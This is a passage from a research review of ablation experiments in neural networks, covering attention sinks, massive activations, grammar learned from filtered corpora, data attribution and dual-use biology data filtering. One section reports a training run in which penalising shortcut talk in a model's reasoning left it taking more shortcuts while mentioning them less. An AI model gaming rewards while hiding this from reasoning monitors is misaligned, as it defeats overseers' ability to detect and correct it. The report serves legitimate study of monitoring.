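Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that networks need selective neurons, but only briefly and early in training. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiments, in which accuracy held up or rose even though the penalty applied throughout training. Differences in the networks and image sets may explain the conflict. Either way, a structure's early appearance is poor evidence about whether the finished network needs it. Syntactic attention and class-selective neurons both appear abruptly and early, but suppressing them permanently did lasting harm only in BERT.

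### Removing the sign and keeping the behaviour

All these penalties act on a measurable indicator of a mechanism, such as attention weights or average responses. Training lowers the penalty by whatever change to the model's parameters is easiest. That change may disable the mechanism or alter the indicator while leaving the mechanism in place.

A language model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, can be a sign of this kind. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

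Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so the penalty would have seemed to work if the experimenters had looked only there. But features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, according to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

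If the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then there were roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer words or less often within each solution, so the fall in vocabulary greatly overstated the fall in mentioned shortcuts.

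Google also had a comparable run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. It does not establish that the pressure caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which might have happened in any run that rewarded high scores. Testing that would require counting the same solution features in both runs.

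Telling whether a penalty removed a mechanism or only its visible sign requires a measurement that the penalty does not act on directly. Google used the solutions, and Şahin and colleagues used a test of copying, which their models still passed after the penalty on induction attention. For BERT, a low attachment score could not show this, because it is computed from the same attention weights that Chen and colleagues penalised. The penalty did not act directly on the BLiMP scores, and they fell, so it must have removed something the models used for grammar. If they had stayed level, the result would have been ambiguous, because BERT might not need syntactic attention or might be doing the same work where the attachment score could not detect it.

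## Attention sinks and massive activations separated by changing the architecture

In the BERT experiments, researchers tried to link a structure inside the network to an ability they could measure only through test scores. Testing whether one internal structure requires another is easier, because researchers can measure both in every retrained model. They have done this for attention sinks and massive activations, with unusually clear results.

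An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few channels (positions in the list of numbers representing a token) for a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes one common definition, under which the value is larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations make it hard to run a model with low-precision numbers.

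Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. Observing ordinary models therefore can't show whether sinks require massive activations, whether massive activations require sinks, or whether some other feature of the design produces both.

### How an extreme value becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how attention sinks and massive activations arise in trained Llama and Qwen models. Each layer of these models has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few channels of certain tokens. These values persist through most of the network because later blocks add little by comparison, until a block near the end cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks creates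 the extreme values and the 62nd cancels them.

Massive activations usually appear on the first token because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Attention therefore transforms it the same way whatever text follows, and pushes it towards a direction that the early feed-forward block strongly amplifies. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when they came first, so a token's position matters far more than its meaning.

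Before each block, the model normalises the token's list $h$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose $d$ is 4,096, one channel holds 3,000, and every other channel is about 1 in size. After normalisation, the extreme channel holds about 64 and the others about 0.02. A second token with the same extreme channel but quite different small values ends up with almost the same list.

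Heads compute their keys from the normalised activations, so a token with massive activations has nearly the same key in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key better than they match ordinary keys, so that it attends to that token by default. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, add that the values at the sink are close to zero, so a head that attends to it contributes almost nothing.

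This explains how massive activations can produce sinks, but a model might have other ways to give the first token a recognisable key.

### Removing one and keeping the other

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, although the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion. For each model, they recorded the largest activation and the share of attention heads with a sink. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave more than 30% of its attention, on average, to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

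| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalise attention inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Shrink heads from 128 dimensions to 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Add a gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
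| Add one gate per token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the ordinary design, nothing limits the values that a block can add, but normalising the block's output caps them. DynamicTanh squashes each number separately, so an extreme value in one channel no longer shrinks all the others or turns the list into a constant. All three changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activations. Sinks remained about as common or became more common, and perplexity did not get worse. A transformer can therefore form sinks without massive activations. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its default, but its heads must have identified that token in another way.

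Moving the loss to later positions had the opposite effect. The share of heads with a sink fell by more than two thirds, while the largest activation grew tenfold.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In their version, one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. The pattern rules out general damage. If a change had simply made the network learn badly, both measures might have fallen, and perplexity should have risen. But when the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, sinks and perplexity hardly changed.

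The evidence for massive activations without sinks is less secure. Sun and colleagues counted sinks on 64-token texts in every model, but the long-context models were not directly trained on predictions that early in a text. Training may therefore have done little to make their heads learn a default there, and tokens after position 1,024 may still have attended heavily to the first token. Counting sinks at the later positions would settle this.

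Each variant also has only one result, with no measure of variation between seeds. The tests of ordinary training settings give a rough idea of how much the numbers can vary for other reasons. Across five learning rates, the share of heads with a sink ranged from 18.6% to 51.5%, and the largest activation from 1,447 to 3,818. The difference between 46.0% and 44.7% is therefore too small to interpret, but 4.5% of heads and an activation of 92 are far outside these ranges.

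Some training settings also separated attention sinks from massive activations. Doubling the amount of training text raised the share of heads with a sink to 63.3% but halved the largest activation. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while sinks became less common. The rise in activation fits the experiments of McClendon and colleagues, who continued training a much smaller model from near the peak of its activations. The overall scale of the activations kept rising without weight decay and fell with it.

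### Smaller heads and gates

If a sink depends on a key that is distinct from the others, sinks should be harder to form in very small heads, because their keys have few dimensions in which to differ. The share of heads with a sink rose with head dimension, from 4.1% at 8 to 9.8% at 16, 27.9% at 32, 37.7% at 64 and 46.0% at 128. Massive activations also grew, and perplexity fell from 11.3 to 10.1.

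Shrinking the heads also shrinks the whole attention block. To control for this, Sun and colleagues used 512 heads of dimension 8, which have the same total size as the usual 32 heads of dimension 128. Only 11.0% of those heads had a sink, so the size of each head matters even when total size is fixed. But perplexity was still worse, at 10.7, and poor training settings generally reduced sinks too, so some of the fall may have occurred because the network learned less well.

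The gates give better evidence about what sinks are for. A gate multiplies the output of attention by a number between 0 and 1, so it can switch a head off without a sink. When the network computed this number from the token's current state, separately for each channel or each head, sinks almost disappeared and perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.1. Gates with fixed learned values left sinks in more than 41% of heads. This control shows that adding a multiplication was not enough, because the head had to be able to switch off in some contexts and not in others.

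A single gate shared by all heads removed most of the massive activations but left sinks in 31.2% of heads. This makes sense if different heads need to switch off at different times. Zihan Qiu and colleagues had obtained a similar result in a model with 15 billion weights, according to figures that Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, reproduce. With a gate shared across heads, the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 286, while the share of attention on the first token fell only from 46.7% to 30.1%. With separate gates for each head, the two figures fell to 94 and 4.8%. (Qiu's percentages are shares of attention, not shares of heads, so their closeness to Sun's is a coincidence.)

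### A task that forces softmax attention to form a sink

Standard attention uses softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that, on one task, this constraint forces the model to form an attention sink.

Each sequence in the task begins with a marker that carries no information, followed by random tokens, one of which is flagged as the trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. By the theorem, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if a model with a single attention layer has a low enough worst error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it gives the marker at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at every position except the trigger.

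The proof is by contradiction:

1. At the first position, the model can attend only to the marker and must output zero. The marker's value must therefore be about zero.
2. Suppose that at some later position without a trigger, the model gives 30% of its attention to an ordinary token. The output must still be zero, so that token's value must be about zero too. Short sequences rule out the possibility that several tokens cancel each other.
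3. The model computes a token's value in the same way wherever it is needed. When the trigger arrives, this token therefore contributes almost nothing to the output.
4. The correct average depends on the token, so the model gets it wrong.

Only the marker can have a value of zero without any loss of information, so the model has to put its unwanted attention there.

The argument does not apply to ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights add up to 1, so all the weights can be zero at once. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no attention on the marker, and also trained matched softmax and ReLU models on sequences of 16 tokens. Wherever there was no trigger, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the marker, while the ReLU model put almost none on it and was about as accurate. No number in the input exceeded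 1, so the softmax model's sink did not depend on massive activations in the input.

The task is narrow, with random vectors as tokens, and the theorem applies only to an almost perfect model, whereas a language model can tolerate a head that adds a little noise. For deeper networks, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must exist in some layer at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, at least one head put almost no attention on the marker. Still, some heads in real language models behave similarly. Federico Barbero and colleagues described one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

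The theorem also fits the results with gates. A gated head can output zero wherever it attends, so the second step of the proof no longer holds.

### Why ordinary models grow massive activations

All three of Sun's variants that kept sinks without massive activations had altered normalisation, so they leave open whether sinks need massive activations under standard normalisation. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) provides evidence that they do not, and offers a theory of why massive activations arise.

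Their theory concerns the training signal, which travels backwards through the network. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the signal that arrives at the head's output for token $t$, then the signal that reaches the value of token $s$ is

$$\sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t.$$

A sink receives attention from most later tokens, so it also receives training signals from them. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao examined, the signal at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalisation scales the signal passed to earlier layers roughly in inverse proportion to the token's overall magnitude, so a massive activation at the sink keeps an oversized signal from reaching those layers.

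If this is right, weakening the signal by other means should shrink massive activations but leave sinks in place. Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with a modification called V-scale, which weakens the signal on the path through the values. They also trained a control in which only the backward signal changed. In both, massive activations shrank and sinks remained, as predicted. These models kept the standard normalisation before each block, so the objection to Sun's variants does not apply to them.

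The theory suggests that sinks encourage massive activations during training, while in Sun's account massive activations produce sinks when the finished model runs. Both can be true of the same model. The theory is harder to reconcile with Sun's long-context models, which had few sinks but the largest activations of all. The conflict would disappear if tokens after the 64th in those models still attended heavily to the first token, which a count on 64-token texts would miss.

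*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) offers a related reason why gates remove both attention sinks and massive activations. A nearly closed gate shrinks both the sink's contribution to the output and the training signal that flows back to the sink.

### A gate that stayed open

Rizwan and colleagues tested a gate in much smaller models, with about 1 million weights and three seeds. The gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but the average share of attention on the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. The three ungated models had shares of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so a fall of 5.5 points could easily be due to chance.

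This looks like another case of massive activations falling without a matching fall in sinks, but it is weak evidence about what a working gate does. The gate values averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu's large model, so these gates were open most of the time. Rizwan and colleagues found this because they measured the gates instead of assuming the network would use them. Without that measurement, the result might have seemed to contradict the larger experiments.

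They also trained the ungated model with a loss only on the final answer. Attention on the first token fell to 4.9%, and the largest activation fell to 26.2. The 4.9% is an average over positions, most of which had no loss, as in Sun's long-context models, so it may understate how much the answer position attended to the first token.

### What finished models depend on

Retraining shows that sinks can form without massive activations, but in some finished models the sinks depend on those activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. This kept the token's magnitude within about twice that of the other tokens and reduced the share of heads with a sink from 85–100% to zero. Li's *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports the same result in this model from clamping three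 channels.

These findings are compatible with the retrained variants. The heads of LLaMA3 8B had learned to find the first token by its massive activations, and they had no further training in which to learn another way. A network trained without massive activations can learn another way during training, as the network in the animal-photograph example learned to use coats instead of outlines.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes sinks to massive activations because sinks appear in the layer immediately after the one that creates the extreme values. This is good evidence that sinks depend on massive activations in the models studied, but the retrained models show that sinks can form without them.

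GPT-2 uses a different circuit. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) intervened on its parts while the finished model was running:

| Intervention | Attention to the first token, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Set the learned constants in the queries to zero | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second token's positional encoding | 3.0% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 50.3% |
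| Erase the key weights for three extreme channels | 65.2% |
| Erase the key weights for three random channels | 100.0% |

Each of these parts matters in GPT-2, but other transformers form sinks without query constants, without feed-forward blocks or without positional encodings. From the test-time results alone, an experimenter might have concluded that sinks in general need all of these parts.

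Sun's gated models have hardly any sinks and predict text as well as the ordinary model, but this does not show that sinks do nothing in models that have them. An ordinary head has no gate, so the sink may be its only way to switch off. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that when a language model with a limited memory discards the first few tokens of a text, its perplexity rises by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four of those tokens prevents this. Shi and colleagues found that moderately weakening sinks improved performance, but they advise against eliminating them.

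Image generators may depend on sinks much less. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), removing sinks from a trained model changed the score for how well its images matched 553 prompts by only about 0.001. The paper notes that other capabilities might still need sinks.

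## Removing training data: grammar learned without its examples

Researchers can also remove part of the training data while keeping the architecture and loss the same. If the model still acquires a skill, the missing examples were not necessary for learning it. But a model can learn the same thing from a large corpus in many ways, so experimenters have to work out what it learned the skill from instead. Much of this work concerns grammar, because linguists have long debated how people come to accept kinds of sentences they have rarely or never heard.

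### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", in which the singular article "a" goes with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed this construction from a 100-million-word corpus and trained small transformers on the rest. They had found it in 2,448 of the corpus's 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%.

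They tested the models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable, using instances of the construction that did not occur in the corpus. Each instance competed with four damaged versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model passed only if it scored the intact phrase $C$ above all four. The score was

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_{\text{unigram}}(C)},$$

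where $|C|$ is the number of tokens and $p_{\text{unigram}}$ multiplies the frequencies of the individual tokens in the training corpus. Dividing by these frequencies matters here, because removing sentences also changes how common each word is.

Averaged over three seeds, the models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and those trained without the construction passed 47%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, which assumes the four comparisons are independent coin flips. If all five versions were equally likely to score highest, chance would be 20%, but 47% is far above that too.

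In another run, they replaced every instance of the construction with a scrambled form, such as "five beautiful a days". The resulting models passed about 43% of the tests on the real construction, which they had never seen, compared with 37% on the scrambled form they were trained on. Their success on the real construction must therefore come from something else in the corpus.

So a model can learn much of this construction without any examples of it. The ordinary models, which were trained with the examples, scored 23 points higher, so they probably did learn from them. Misra and Mahowald found further support for this when they kept only half of the examples. The models usually gave new instances higher scores when that half contained a wide variety of words. These experiments measured only the probabilities the networks assigned, so they do not show how the networks compute the preference.

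### Removing the relatives as well

To find out where the knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald removed other phrases that might help a model learn the same grammar. For example, "a few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and "six months is a long time" treats a plural amount as singular.

| Also removed | Utterances | Score for the construction when its own examples were missing too |
|---|---|---|
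| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost unchanged |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Much lower |
| Those, and plural amounts treated as singular | 62,744 | Much lower |
| Enough phrases to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | 571,874 | Much lower |
| Random utterances without any of these patterns | 571,874 | Little changed |

Removing the related phrases had much less effect when the construction's own examples stayed in the corpus. Double ablations are used to detect this pattern. The direct examples and the related phrases partly substitute for each other, so the contribution of the related phrases is clear only when the direct examples are also missing. The two sources are not fully redundant, because removing the direct examples alone lowered the score by 23 points.

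The effect of making adjectives and numerals equally common may be shallow, since it also appeared in a model that only counts four-word sequences. The other removals had little effect on that model, which suggests that the transformers learned something more abstract from phrases like "a few plums". However, the scores in this experiment are averages for the intact phrase only. They could have fallen because the models assigned lower probability to "a" before any plural noun, in which case scores for the damaged versions might have fallen as much. Reporting the five-way test for each removal would show whether this happened.

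Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, used the same design for "let alone", a rarer construction that occurs fewer than 300 times in the same corpus, as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate". Their test, on which guessing would score 25%, covered three rules: "let alone" needs a negative such as "couldn't", it cannot join two full clauses, and it cannot appear in a cleft such as "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift".

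| Removed from the corpus | Needs a negative | Cannot join full clauses | Cannot appear in a cleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% |
| "Let alone" and similar phrases, such as "much less" | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Those, and phrases with "more than" or "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| Every sentence with "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Every sentence with "alone" | 85.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

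The first two removals did little harm, and accuracy on one rule rose. Scivetti and colleagues interpret the collapse in the last two rows as evidence that the models build on what they have learned about the separate words. But these models had never trained on one of the words in the test sentence, so that word's random initial values may have disrupted everything else. Scores near 0%, well below chance, suggest that something consistently pushed the models toward the wrong answer, not just that they lacked knowledge.

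The models did not learn what "let alone" means, even from the full corpus. They scored 4.9% on a test of whether the second item ranks higher on the relevant scale, such as weight. Removing data therefore could not show where knowledge of the meaning comes from.

### Searching for the evidence instead of guessing it

Misra and Mahowald had to think of each related phrase themselves, whereas Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, found candidates automatically using influence functions. These estimate how a small change in the weight of one training sentence would change a model's behaviour. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their estimated influence on the model's grammatical preferences. They set aside the direct examples, then retrained without the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained.

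Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matched length and word frequency did. This happened for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. General damage to the model does not explain this well, because accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the targeted phenomenon but only 0.3 on the others.

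For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of them did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. But Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, so this does not show that direct examples matter less. The direct examples also stayed in the corpus when the indirect ones were removed, so the results show what helps a model that has both kinds of evidence. Removing both together would show whether a model also relies on the indirect sentences when it has no direct examples.

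### When removal does destroy the skill

Models do not always learn a grammatical rule without its examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed examples of four phenomena from much larger corpora, of up to 5.6 billion tokens. One was the use of words like "anymore", which need a negative: "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" is not in standard English. With the largest corpus, filtering lowered accuracy on this phenomenon from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%. With the two largest corpora, accuracy fell to chance or below on three of the four phenomena. The exception was the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars".

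Some of these falls are weaker evidence than they seem. On word order in questions, the unfiltered model scored only 58.7% with the largest corpus and 39.3% with the next largest, so it showed little or no learning for filtering to reduce. The result for "anymore" comes from 100 sentence pairs and one seed, but a fall of 32 points is too large for the small test set to explain.

The choice of phenomena may account for part of the conflict with the earlier studies. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose phenomena that depend on a few particular words or on rare sentence types. Removing every sentence in which "anymore" follows a negative removes most of what a model could learn about the word, whereas a model trained without "let alone" can still learn about "let" from other sentences.

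They also removed sentences linking the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. Some answers improved, for example because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A small average change can therefore include both lost and gained facts.

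### Missed examples, lost tokens and a changed mix of text

A model might learn a construction from examples that the filter missed. Misra and Mahowald checked their filter by hand and found that it caught 17 of 18 instances. At that rate, it would have missed about 140 in the corpus. They assumed 300 to be safe, and tested whether so few could matter by replacing 300 of the real examples with a scrambled form. The models' scores hardly changed on either form. This suggests that the missed examples matter little, but the scrambled form has no related constructions in the corpus to help the model learn it, so 300 genuine examples might teach more. A better control would put 300 genuine examples back into the filtered corpus and measure the gain in scores.

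Missed examples become a bigger problem as the corpus grows. A filter that misses 1% of the examples leaves 10 out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect this is why their models still learned the rule about "there are".

Filtering also leaves less text to train on. Misra and Mahowald made up the difference by repeating other utterances, so that every model processed the same number of tokens. The filtered training data could still be less varied, so they also needed the run with random utterances removed.

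Removing examples may also change the remaining text in other ways. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that removing direct examples had no consistent effect across phenomena and models, and sometimes seemed to help models learn how English forms questions. Removal may have helped because the direct examples were unusually complex sentences, so the corpus was simpler without them. To control for this, researchers can remove other sentences of similar complexity, much as Dai and colleagues matched length and word frequency.

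When researchers remove a whole subject from the training data, they usually check the effect on a neighbouring subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text and also measured the loss on biology papers. Removing whole documents discards harmless passages too. At the same loss on medical text, models did better on biology when the filter targeted individual tokens rather than whole documents.

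### Two counterfactuals in data attribution

Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. Researchers can ask about new models on average or about one particular run. Let $A(D, s)$ again be the trained weights, this time for data $D$ and seed $s$, and $B$ the measured behaviour. For the first question, they train many new models on random subsets $S$ of the data, with fresh seeds, and average the effect of adding an example $z$:

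$$\mathbb{E}_{S,s}\big[B(A(S \cup \{z\}, s)) - B(A(S, s))\big].$$

For the second, they keep the seed $s_0$ of the original run and remove only $z$:

$$B(A(D, s_0)) - B(A(D \setminus \{z\}, s_0)).$$

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the choice of subset makes no difference, and four seeds give these accuracies:

| Seed | With $z$ | Without $z$ | Effect of $z$ in this run |
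|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | +40 points |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | −40 points |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The average effect is zero, but the first model would have been 40 points worse without $z$. Biderman and colleagues point out that such differences can arise from data order, among other things, because examples have more influence when they come late in training.

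In *MAGIC*, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom show that the second question is harder. Someone who could answer it perfectly for every seed could average those answers to answer the first, but the average alone doesn't determine the answer for each seed. In the table, 70% perfectly predicts the average accuracy without $z$ but is off by 20 points for two of the four runs.

The table has the same four accuracies with and without $z$, so comparing the whole distribution of outcomes, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose, would also miss the effect. It is visible only when we pair the runs by seed.

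The random subsets can cause the opposite disagreement. Suppose $z$ and another example $y$ state the same fact, and a model trained on either or both scores 90%, while a model trained on neither scores 10%. Removing $z$ from the full data has no effect in any run, because $y$ remains. But if each subset contains half of the data, $y$ is missing about half of the time. In those cases, adding $z$ raises the score by 80 points, so its average effect is about 40 points.

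Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too much compute, so Ilyas and Engstrom calculate how the final result would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight, by differentiating through the entire training run. They then add up these responses to predict the effect of removing a group of examples. When they removed a random 1% of the data, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses of retrained image classifiers, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data.

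Adding up individual effects cannot capture redundancy. In the example with $y$ and $z$, removing either one alone from the full data has no effect, so the predicted effect of removing both is also zero, but the true effect is 80 points. The same problem arises when predicting the effect of removing every instance of a construction, so retraining is the safer test.

The grammar experiments also differ in how they handle randomness in training. Misra and Mahowald averaged over seeds. Dai and colleagues kept each model's initial weights and data order fixed, so their comparisons are paired. Sindlinger and colleagues kept the initial weights but shuffled the data independently, so part of each difference they report could come from the new order.

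### Filtering biology text from a larger model

Developers also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Their stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents in the main phase of training, and the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to match the token count. In a milder version, the researchers replaced some of the removed documents with other scientific text that a classifier had approved, which kept the share of science similar.

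The filtered models knew much less about the target subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on it. The filtered models showed no apparent overall decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

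These comparisons depend on having an unfiltered model trained in the same way. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, has no such counterpart. Its developers excluded some viral genomes from the training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed if it had been trained on them.

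A low score could mean that the model lacks the information or that it lacks a mechanism for using it. To distinguish these, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. They could still find the relevant part of the passage and apply it to the question, so they mainly lacked stored knowledge. But the questions were meant to be easy for anyone with the abstract, so they do not test whether the models could handle harder reasoning about the subject.

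Some models learned the material and then underwent circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that such text produces. They did poorly even when given the abstract, because the treatment had impaired their ability to use the information. The Hapax model of Şahin and colleagues could still recall facts such as capital cities, but it often failed to pick an answer out of its prompt.

How quickly a filtered model relearns the removed subject is also evidence, but the apparent speed depends on what is measured. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion weights matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles after further training on only 100,000 tokens of such articles. That is far too little text to teach medicine, so much of the original gap in loss probably came from unfamiliar vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues measured question answering instead,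 and their filtered models substantially resisted relearning over about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject.

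## Models trained identically except for the random seed

When an ablation compares single runs, much of the difference can be due to the random seed. In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) trained a standard 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103 with five seeds and got perplexities of 18.25, 18.49, 18.54, 18.83 and 19.13. They also trained 20 altered models, one seed each, with the attention and feed-forward blocks in random order. Twelve of these beat the worst standard run, but only one beat the best. With a single standard run, a researcher might have concluded that shuffling the blocks usually helps or that it almost never does, depending on the seed.

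A training run can fail because of its seed alone. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary recipe that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If one of those three had been the only run of an ablation, the experimenter would probably have blamed the ablation for its high perplexity.

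### Equal test scores, different rules

Runs with the same score can also work differently. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correct. Two rules fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule requires a string to have as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, so "(())" passes both rules and "))((" passes only the counting rule.

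All 270 models got at least 99% of such strings right. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that have equal counts but are not properly nested. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that follows that rule gets 100% and a model that counts gets 0%. On this test, 66 models scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, including zero. Each of these 18 configurations had 15 runs, one for each combination of five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order often moved the score by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

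Some models in this population were trained without weight decay, which serves as a training ablation. All 60 one-layer models with weight decay followed the counting rule. Of the 30 without it, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol alone and scored about 55%, while the rest counted. Accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal this difference. An experimenter who retrained a single one-layer model without weight decay would have had a 40% chance of seeing no change on the new strings either.

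Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, since one-layer models that ended up counting often seemed to use it earlier in training. If so, weight decay would remove a circuit that no longer affects the training loss. But the effect of weight decay depended on depth. It made one- and three-layer models more likely to count and two-layer models more likely to nest, so testing only one depth could have led to the wrong general conclusion.

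The models' attention patterns partly predicted which rule they followed. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the new strings. About a third of the models that scored above 50% had no such head, so its presence is stronger evidence that a model checks nesting than its absence is that a model only counts.

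When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, some models got worse at nesting, as expected if the heads carried out the rule, but models with the more common type of head got better at it. Those heads were correlated with nesting but interfered with it, perhaps because they were a by-product of learning the rule or because they malfunctioned on unfamiliar strings. On familiar strings, this intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average.

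A second population of 79 models, which differed essentially only in random seed, learned to turn statements into questions. Here too, a type of attention head predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, but switching it off changed almost nothing. Comparing seeds can therefore show which internal features accompany a behaviour, but not that they cause it.

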